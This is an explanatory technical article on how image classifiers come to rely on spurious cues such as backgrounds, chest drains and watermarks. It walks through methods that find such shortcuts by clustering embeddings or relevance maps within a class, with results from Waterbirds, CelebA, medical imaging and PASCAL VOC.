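# Detecting spurious correlations and shortcut features in image classifiers through within-class structure

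## How a classifier comes to rely on background, pose or context

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which process the image through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the ones it receives. The vector that reaches the last layer is the image's embedding. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, it has 2,048 entries. The last layer is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of those entries for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest sum. Anything in the image can therefore affect the prediction only through the embedding.

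Image classifiers are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation. The network makes predictions on n labelled images, a loss function penalises each prediction according to how little probability it gave the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The loss does not depend on which part of the image the network used, so if most photographs of cows show grass, the network can lower the average loss by relying on the grass rather than the cow.

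A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a class label and a cue that does not define the class. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses the cue to predict the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph carries the same photographer's signature. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. If the task is to classify habitats, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is a spurious cue.

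### Waterbirds

The standard test case is artificial, which makes the counting easy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes to make a dataset called Waterbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl form the class "waterbird", and all other species are "landbirds". The water scenes show oceans or lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set about 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

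| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

The landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are bias-aligned examples, because they carry the cue usually found with their class. The other 240 training images are bias-conflicting. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but gets every bias-conflicting image wrong.

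In the test set, each class is split equally between land and water, so the same rule scores exactly 50%. But Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and the rule then scores 95% again. Because such an average can hide complete failure on a small group, papers on this subject also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of class and cue.

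After standard training, a ResNet-50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It did better than the background-only rule but was still unreliable on waterbirds against land backgrounds. It had also fitted the training set perfectly, including the exceptions, which a large network can do partly by memorising them. In the same study, stopping training after a single pass through the data gave an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, very close to the rule's 95% and 0%. Class imbalance alone would not produce this pattern, since a model that always answered "landbird" would average only about 77%.

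Why the background, when the bird is also there to be learned? The usual explanation is that networks tend to pick up simpler features first, and that a cue can be less noisy than the features that define the class. The 240 exceptions are then the only thing in the training data that penalises the rule. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, took them out. Worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. (Their starting figure is higher than 60.0% because training setups differ, and worst-group accuracy is sensitive to such choices.)

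The correlation does not make every model rely on a shortcut, however. *A²* (2026), a study of attention-guided cropping, reports 94.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a baseline built on a 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2 network, which was pretrained without labels. The baseline uses only the centre of each image, where the birds tend to be, so the crop accounts for some of that accuracy. A small DINOv2 network with the same crop reached 78.7%.

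### Correlated, encoded, used

A cue can be correlated with a class in the data, encoded in the embedding, or used for the prediction, and these are often confused. Anyone who has labels for the cue can check correlation by counting how often the cue appears with each class. To check encoding, researchers usually train a linear probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the cue from the frozen embedding. If the probe succeeds on new images, the embedding encodes the cue. Use is harder to establish because it depends on how the prediction would change if the cue changed and the rest of the image did not.

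*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a successful probe does not show that a network uses the information recovered, because a network can carry information that no later computation uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers i, j and k, and its hidden layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit affects the output. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, yet overwriting that unit with any value would leave the output unchanged.

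The same gap shows up on Waterbirds. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, froze three pretrained networks and found that a linear layer could predict both bird type and background well from their embeddings. They then trained linear bird classifiers on the frozen ResNet-50 embeddings. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% with the ordinary, skewed training set to 82.9% with training images split evenly between land and water backgrounds, although only the weights of the linear layer differed.

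This also works with networks that were trained on the skewed data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that such networks relied heavily on the background but had still learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained on data without the correlation. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared standard training with a method that optimises directly for the worst group. The method's advantage came largely from how the last layer weighted the features, and very little from better features. These results suggest that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the relevant features too, but its final layer gives the shortcut more weight.

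### Backgrounds and poses in ordinary photographs

Waterbirds has two classes that were deliberately correlated with two kinds of background. ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most research on image classifiers, is much messier. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and mark which of sixteen factors differed. The annotators marked pose and background each for around 80% of images. These figures are high partly because two photographs almost never have the same background, and both fell when the researchers counted only the main difference for each image. Images of dogs differ more than most in pose and background, while images of clothing and home appliances differ more in pattern and colour.

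Across some 2,200 models, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that mistakes were most associated with unusual texture, subcategories such as particular breeds, and objects blocking the view, rather than with the most common differences between images. For one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, these three factors were about twice as common among its errors as in the validation set overall. Most models did comparatively well on images that differed in pose or background.

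The poses in ImageNet are mostly ones that a photographer would choose. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, rendered 17 three-dimensional objects at angles far from upright and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5. The network with the smallest drop was trained on 300 million images. The best networks did better without the natural background, apparently because an upright scene clashed with a tilted object. Weaker networks did better when only the object was tilted than when the whole image was rotated, which suggests that the upright background helped them.

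Unusual backgrounds can reduce accuracy more than ImageNet-X suggests. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted each object back onto either its own background or one from another image. The table gives accuracy in percent for objects at the centre of the frame. Large objects take up a quarter of the image and small ones a sixteenth.

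| Model | Standard images | Large, own background | Large, random background | Small, own background | Small, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Hiera | 84.5 | 74.1 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 41.4 | 5.4 |

Shrinking and pasting an object lowers accuracy on any background, so the useful comparison is between columns with the same object size. Hiera and MViTv2 are newer than ResNet-50 and more accurate on standard images, but a random background lowers their accuracy more. Some of the loss may come from the pasting itself, because the researchers moved whole rectangles, and a rectangle of lawn stands out more on a beach than on the lawn it came from.

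Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used proper object outlines and varied the background by degrees, from scenes typical of related classes to scenes typical of very distant ones. All 35 of their models got worse as the distance grew, losing roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant backgrounds. With the object erased, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. In one vision transformer, they also found errors in which many individual patches still pointed to the correct object although the final answer was wrong, another case of a network encoding information that it does not use.

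Models that connect images with language also have this problem. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP, which matches images to captions, scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 70.6%, even with an instruction to ignore the background. In *ORIC* (2025), four question-answering models were nearly perfect at detecting whether an object was present when the answer fitted the scene, but did substantially worse when it did not.

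### Grouping images that share a label

Waterbirds includes background labels, but usually nobody has labelled the cue, or even thought of it, so the researcher has to find it in the images. One way to start is clustering, which automatically sorts examples into groups, or clusters, that are similar by some chosen measure, such as the distance between their embeddings.

The simplest method is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data. It assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as a mix of k bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and share of the examples. It gives each example a probability of belonging to each distribution, and it works better than k-means when clusters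 are stretched or unequal in size.

Both methods need a value for k, which researchers often choose using the silhouette score. For one example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). If a = 2 and b = 8, the score is 0.75, which indicates a good fit. A score near zero means the example lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to the other cluster. Researchers try several values of k and keep the one with the highest average score. However, the score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that a class should be left whole, and k-means will split even data with no cluster structure into k clusters.

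Clustering the entire Waterbirds training set would reveal little, because a split by bird and a split by background agree on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, and two clusters could reflect either. The 1,113 waterbirds all have the same label, so clusters among them must reflect some other difference. It may be the background, with 1,057 images on water and 56 on land, but it may equally be ocean versus lake, gulls versus mallards, the bird's pose, or an artefact such as a watermark. Within-class structure refers to such groupings and directions of variation among images with the same label. A slice is a subset whose members actually share a trait, such as waterbirds on land, and a cluster is an attempt to recover one. Slices can matter even without a shortcut, as when a medical label combines subtypes that a model handles unequally, a problem known as hidden stratification. Researchers also cluster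 attribution maps, which score how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to a prediction. The best-known cue exposed by such maps is a watermark on horse photographs.

A group within a class is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. It does not even establish a correlation with the label, because that also depends on the other classes. If landbirds also appeared on water 95% of the time, the waterbirds would still fall into the same two groups, of 1,057 and 56, but the background would not help predict the label. Clusters of embeddings also do not show what a classifier's predictions depend on. The two classifiers that Darbinyan and colleagues trained on frozen ResNet-50 embeddings differ by more than 20 points in worst-group accuracy, but clustering the waterbirds' embeddings would give the same clusters for both.

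## Grouping the images of a class by their embeddings

In medical imaging, a single label often covers conditions that look quite different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A model can then do badly on an unlabelled part of a class, a problem that Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call hidden stratification and study in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

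They first measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each divided into five subclasses. A network trained only on the broad labels was sometimes more than 30 points less accurate on one subclass than on its class as a whole. Chance explains only part of this, since shuffling the subclass labels within each class reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average. Accuracy on a subclass also dropped when it was made rarer in the training set. When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

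They expected poor results on rare subclasses, on subclasses with unreliable labels or subtle features, and on images that lack a spurious cue found in the rest of their class. Their best-known example involves images that lack such a cue.

### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but it is there because someone has already diagnosed the pneumothorax. A model that detects drains can therefore score well and still be of little use for untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

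Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a convolutional network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (With the same negative images throughout, an 80:20 mix would give about 0.91 overall, so the figures probably come from slightly different sets of images.)

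The drain may not account for the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and radiologists often miss them too, so even a model that ignored drains might do worse on these cases.

The researchers afterwards tested whether a clustering algorithm could have found the same subsets. For each class, they ran k-means on the test embeddings with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. The table shows the percentage of images in each of the two clusters that belonged to each known subset.

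| Class | Known subset | Whole class | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | With chest drain | 80 | 17 | 84 |
| Carnivores | Bears | 20 | 36 | 6 |
| Outdoor scenes | Forest | 20 | 36 | 8 |
| Household objects | Lamps | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Abnormal bone X-rays | Metal hardware | 11 | 29 | 26 |
| Abnormal bone X-rays | Degenerative joint disease | 43 | 12 | 8 |

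For pneumothorax, the high-error cluster is the informative one because it contains very few drains, whereas drains are hardly more common in the low-error cluster than in the class as a whole. The separation is weaker on CIFAR-100 and fails on the bone X-rays, even though the network's AUC was 0.98 on bone X-rays with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. Even a large difference in performance therefore does not guarantee that k-means will separate two subsets.

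The researchers also knew about the drains before they clustered anything. Their experiment shows that the clusters contained evidence of the drains, but not that someone who didn't know about them would have noticed it. They used error rates to choose which clusters to examine, as does UDIS, a later method.

### Why standard training fails on rare subclasses

In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2022), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues developed within-class clustering into a full procedure called GEORGE, which they first presented in 2020. GEORGE is based on a generative model, a simplified mathematical description of how labelled images arise.

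In this model, every image has a hidden list of attributes Z = (Z₁, …, Zₖ), each equal to −1 or +1. For Waterbirds, the attributes would be the type of bird and the type of background. Each combination of attributes is a subclass. Each image also has a vector of features V, and each feature follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the attributes. A fixed function g turns the features into an image, X = g(V), and another function h gives the label, Y = h(Z). When the label depends on only some of the attributes, the others divide each class into hidden subclasses. If a network could invert g and recover V, each subclass would form a Gaussian cluster, which is the structure a Gaussian mixture model is designed to fit.

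Sohoni and colleagues used a small example to show what this implies for standard training. It has two attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, and the label is Z₂. It also has two features, V₁, centred at 4Z₁, and V₂, centred at Z₁ + 3Z₂. In Waterbirds terms, V₁ is the background and V₂ is mostly the bird. The two attributes disagree in a share α of each class, as with a waterbird on land. A linear model predicts +1 when its score is positive, and the last two columns give two possible scores at the centre of each subclass.

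| Label | Centre (V₁, V₂) | Share of data | V₁ + V₂ | 4V₂ − V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (4, 4) | (1 − α)/2 | 8 | 12 |
| +1 | (−4, 2) | α/2 | −2 | 12 |
| −1 | (4, −2) | α/2 | 2 | −12 |
| −1 | (−4, −4) | (1 − α)/2 | −8 | −12 |

The two large subclasses are equally far apart in both features. If the size of the weights is limited, a linear model separates them best by weighting the features equally. The rare subclasses contribute to the average loss only in proportion to α, so as α shrinks, standard training approaches the score V₁ + V₂, which is wrong for both rare subclasses. Minimising the loss of the worst subclass instead leads to the score 4V₂ − V₁, which is right for all four.

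The researchers proved that, for data of this kind, accuracy on the rare subclasses approaches zero under standard training and 100% under worst-subclass training. The two models have the same features and differ only in their weights, much as in the Waterbirds experiments where retraining the last layer was enough to reduce reliance on the background.

A subclass can also be weak because its images look like those of another class, in which case no choice of weights will help. Sohoni and colleagues call this inherent hardness.

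They also explain why clustering may find the subclasses that matter. If two subclasses had identical distributions of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both, because its prediction depends only on the embedding. A difference in accuracy therefore means the subclasses are at least partly separable. Suppose two subclasses are the same size and the model classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other correctly. Then 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of the images it gets wrong come from the second subclass. But partly separable subclasses need not form distinct clusters, as the bone X-rays showed.

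### From embeddings to estimated groups

GEORGE runs in five steps:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels with standard training, and compute the embedding of every image.
2. Reduce each embedding to one or two numbers. The usual tool is UMAP, which maps points into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. The alternative is the "loss component", a single number for how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of the boundary between the classes.
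3. Cluster each class separately with a Gaussian mixture model. Try every number of clusters from 2 to 10, and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a cluster of its own if its images score better that way and there are enough of them. (GEORGE skips this step when it uses the loss component.)
5. Treat the clusters as groups. The lowest accuracy on any cluster is the estimate of worst-group accuracy, and a second network trains to minimise the loss on the worst cluster.

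The fourth step is needed because k-means and ordinary mixture models often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and a small cluster may be the rare subclass that the procedure is meant to find. Using many clusters instead also works badly. In a test with handwritten digits, the second network's worst-group accuracy rose from 95.0% with 2 clusters per class to 96.3% with 5, but fell to 90.8% with 100, when the clusters were fragments.

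### How well the clusters matched known groups

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on Waterbirds and three other datasets. U-MNIST consists of handwritten digits labeled "below 5" or "5 or above", with 95% of the eights removed. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model has to classify as blond or not blond; only 6% of the blond people are men. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. All four datasets have subclass labels, which the researchers used only to check the results. The table compares the estimates with the true values for the first network, which had standard training. Figures are percent accuracy, except for ISIC, which uses AUC.

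| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster (estimate) | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| U-MNIST | 98.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| CelebA | 95.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| ISIC | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 |

In every case the estimate is much closer to the truth than the overall figure, so it would have revealed a problem. But on Waterbirds and CelebA it is too optimistic by 13 to 16 points.

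The likely reason is that the clusters mixed the rare group with many other images. For waterbirds on land, the best-matching cluster contained 91% of the group (a recall of 0.91), but the group made up only 19% of the cluster (a precision of 0.19). The training set had 56 such birds, so about 51 of them were in a cluster of roughly 270 images. Results were similar for the blond men in CelebA, with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.14.

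These two datasets are also weaker evidence for clustering embeddings than they seem, because here GEORGE used the loss component instead of UMAP. The researchers point out that this amounts to little more than picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. This crude method works when most errors come from one rare group, but it doesn't show that photographs of birds fall into natural clusters by background.

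For CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues also tried embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, and got far better clusters. The precision for blond men rose to 0.93, with a recall of 0.68, and among people who were not blond, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. Retraining with the original clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. Retraining with the BiT clusters raised it to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that the same training method reached with the true groups.

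Choosing between the embeddings by silhouette score would have led to the wrong choice, since the score was much lower for the BiT clusters. On the other three datasets, though, the BiT clusters matched the weak subclasses less well than clusters from the network's own embeddings did, and on the digits they never isolated the eights.

### Coloured patches and real subtypes

In the skin-lesion data, the clusters revealed both a spurious cue and a medically meaningful subtype. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion, and the patch makes them very easy to classify as benign. All of the images with patches came from a single collection, SONIC. The labels do not record whether an image has a patch, but in every cluster of benign images, either over 97% had a patch or over 97% had none, according to *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a plain-language account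 by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) of their work.

In 70% of runs, the benign images without a patch split further. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on benign images without a patch and 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Retraining with the true subclass labels barely changed the last two figures, so these lesions may be hard to classify from a photograph.

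Here the images carrying the cue were the easy ones, and performance was worst on a real subtype. In another harmless example, from the digits, the sevens split into two groups in 60% of runs, one with a line through the stem. The researchers had not anticipated this difference.

A clustering algorithm uses only the distances between embeddings, so it splits a class along whatever differences are largest. If a patch changes the embedding more than the type of lesion does, the first split will be by patch. Clusters can also be stable without being meaningful. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) looked for subtypes of endometriosis by clustering measurements computed from scans, which has the same problem as clustering a classifier's embeddings. Two clusters fitted best, with modest silhouette scores of 0.24 to 0.37. When the researchers resampled the data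 and clustered again, the assignments agreed well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.70 to 0.90 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the clusters did not match any clinical type. In one analysis they were strongly associated with the site of the scan, even after correction for site differences, so they probably reflected how each site had made its images.

The source of the embedding partly determines which differences between images are large. A classifier's own embedding tends to emphasise the features that helped it predict the label, while the embedding from a general pretrained network may reflect anything conspicuous in the image. Some later methods use both models. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) combines the predictions of the classifier under study with CLIP embeddings, which it uses to catch artefacts unrelated to the task. For each cluster,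 its mixture model multiplies the probability of an image's embedding by the probability of the classifier's prediction raised to a power γ, so a larger γ gives the predictions more influence over the clusters.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) relies on a pretrained network alone. It clusters each class with affinity propagation, an algorithm that selects representative images and assigns the others to them, without needing the number of clusters in advance. Luo and colleagues then generate extra images for the small clusters and retrain. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, so the clusters must have been related to the true groups. Still, Luo and colleagues treat the clusters only as proxies for those groups, and warn that some small ones may reflect pose or lighting.

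### When a network keeps subclasses apart

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested how well embeddings preserve real subtypes that the labels leave out. They used BREEDS, a hierarchy that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones by appearance. Each broad class in their experiments, such as "bear" or "boat", contained four ImageNet classes. They trained networks on the broad labels only, clustered the embeddings within each broad class, and compared the clusters with the four ImageNet classes.

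The match was poor. One of their measures was purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, k-means reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.37 on three datasets, where putting all the images in one cluster would score 0.25. Purity has to be compared with this baseline because it can be high without any grouping. A single cluster of all the waterbirds would score 0.95, since 95% of them are on water. Ward's method, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the spread least, did slightly better than k-means at best.

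Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled the hierarchy so that each broad class combined four unrelated subclasses. The subclasses now separated much better in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They attribute this to the visual features that images in a natural class share, which let a network predict the label without distinguishing the subclasses. If the subclasses have little in common, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each one.

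This may also explain why drains and patches show up so clearly. A chest drain looks nothing like a collapsed lung, so a network that uses the drain for most cases and the lung for the rest is much like one trained on the shuffled classes. This is an extrapolation, since the study did not include spurious cues.

Several choices in training affected the result:

- **Layer.** In ResNet-50, the separation of subclasses generally improved with depth and was best near the end. In VGG-16 it peaked at the first of the three fully connected layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, moved the peak to an earlier layer without raising it.
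- **Architecture.** A vision transformer separated subclasses less well than ResNet-50. It was also less accurate on the broad labels (81.3% against 92.2% on one dataset), so the architecture may not be the only reason.
- **Loss function.** Training with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss made little difference in most of the network, but it reduced the separation in the last layers, which are the ones that researchers usually cluster.

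Linear probes for the subclasses improved almost steadily from layer to layer, while the clusters did not. An embedding can therefore encode a distinction without separating the images into clusters, and a class that does not split into clusters may still contain a subclass or a cue that a probe would find.

Networks that differed only in their random starting point separated the subclasses about equally well, but they grouped different images together. The adjusted Rand index between runs was low in most layers. The main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes, where the subclasses were also easiest to recover. An interesting cluster found in one network is therefore worth checking for in a second. The length of training also matters, since in most cases the separation fluctuated considerably during training.

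### Following images through several layers

If the best layer varies between networks, one option is to cluster the activations of several layers. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on each chosen layer and describe every image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. For example, an image in cluster 0 at the first layer and cluster 1 at the next three has the path 0→1→1→1.

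They tested the method on a shortcut they had planted. They took the small cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10 and, with 90% probability, gave each cat a red patch and each dog a blue one. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same correlation. When the researchers randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The network had therefore relied on the patch and learned almost nothing about the animals.

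They then clustered four layers, using 10,000 images. Three paths accounted for nearly all of them:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Unlike GEORGE, this method clusters all the images together instead of class by class, but its first two paths reflect patch color and not simply the classes "dog" and "cat". The cats on the first path and the dogs on the second show this. Only two images on the first path lacked a blue patch, so at least 50 of its 52 cats had one. Likewise, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the second path had red patches. Among the dogs alone, 90.6% followed the first path, about the same share as had received a blue patch.

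The number of clusters mattered here too. The second and third paths are identical until the last layer, so the images with unusual colours were in the same clusters as the red ones before then. They were separated only because the researchers used three clusters in the last layer, after trying different numbers and noticing a third region that fitted neither class. Someone who expected two classes and used two clusters could have missed that region.

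Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a network that classifies hair colour in CelebA, where nobody had planted a shortcut. Two of the main paths for blond hair differed only at the first clustered layer. One contained mostly women with darker blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, plus several brown-haired people misclassified as blond. The other contained platinum-blond people against plain black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown. One path for grey hair consisted of men in formal suits. The backgrounds and suits may well be shortcuts, but the only evidence is how the images on each path look. For the coloured patches, there was also the drop to 54%.

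## Grouping the images of a class by the model's explanations

Clusters of embeddings do not depend on the last layer's weights, so they cannot show which cues a classifier uses. Attribution maps can show this because they are calculated backward from the final score, through every weight that contributed to it.

Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for the bird and one for the background, and the score for "waterbird" is their weighted sum. Each entry contributes its value times its weight. A waterbird on water has the entries (1, 1), and a waterbird on land has (1, −1). With weights of 1 and 3, the contributions are (1, 3) for the first image and (1, −3) for the second. With weights of 1 and 0, they are (1, 0) for both. The embeddings differ whatever the weights, but the contributions differ only if the classifier uses the background.

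If a model classifies some images of a class by one cue and the rest by another, the contributions in its explanations should follow two patterns, each forming a cluster. Researchers call such a pattern a prediction strategy.

### From a score to a map

Most of the work on clustering explanations uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score for one class among the pixels of the image. At the output, the relevance is simply the score, f(x). Each layer then passes its relevance down to the layer below in proportion to what each unit contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the activation of i times the connecting weight, the relevance of unit i is

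Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

where m runs over all the units that feed into j. For example, if a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes down 4 and 2. If it received 3 and −1, it passes down 9 and −3. The total is 6 both times, and because every layer preserves the total, the relevances of the pixels add up to f(x). Positive relevance marks pixels that supported the class, and negative relevance marks pixels that counted against it.

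The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same unit would pass down 180 and −174. Researchers use variants that add a small number to the denominator or give more weight to positive contributions, so a map depends partly on the variant they choose.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A person can check a few dozen maps, but may easily miss a cue that appears in only some images of a class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the maps automatically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.) The procedure has six steps:

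1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph in which every map is a node. Set wᵢⱼ = 1 if either map is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise. For n maps, they used k = log n.
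4. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. Here W is the table of all the wᵢⱼ, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.
5. Find the eigenvectors of L, which are the vectors v that satisfy Lv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Sort them from the smallest eigenvalue upwards.
6. Use the eigenvalues to choose the number of clusters. Then describe each map by its entries in the first few eigenvectors, and cluster these descriptions with an ordinary method such as k-means.

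For any vector v that assigns one number to each map, vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)². This sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar numbers to maps in the same densely linked region. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts in the graph. Real graphs rarely separate completely, so researchers look for an eigengap, a jump from eigenvalues near zero to much larger ones.

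If four maps have one link of weight 1 between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which indicates two clusters. Adding a link of weight 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The eigengap still comes after the second eigenvalue, and the second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), so its entries have one sign for maps 1 and 2 and the opposite sign for maps 3 and 4.

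For their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

### Horses, hurdles and aeroplanes

They applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a pretrained neural network they had fine-tuned. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

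About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left, because they came from the same online collection. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps formed four clusters. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding. In the other two, it fell on the tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. These two were probably separate because the tag ends up in a different part of the grid when the two formats are made square.

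When Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed either the photographs themselves or the neural network's maps, the largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The tag covers very few pixels, so the similarity of two photographs depends mostly on their layout and colours. The maps separated the tagged photographs only for the classifier that used the tag.

Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped this classifier from recognising a horse but hardly changed the neural network's output. The Fisher vector classifier also predicted "horse" for a picture of a sports car on a meadow when the tag was added.

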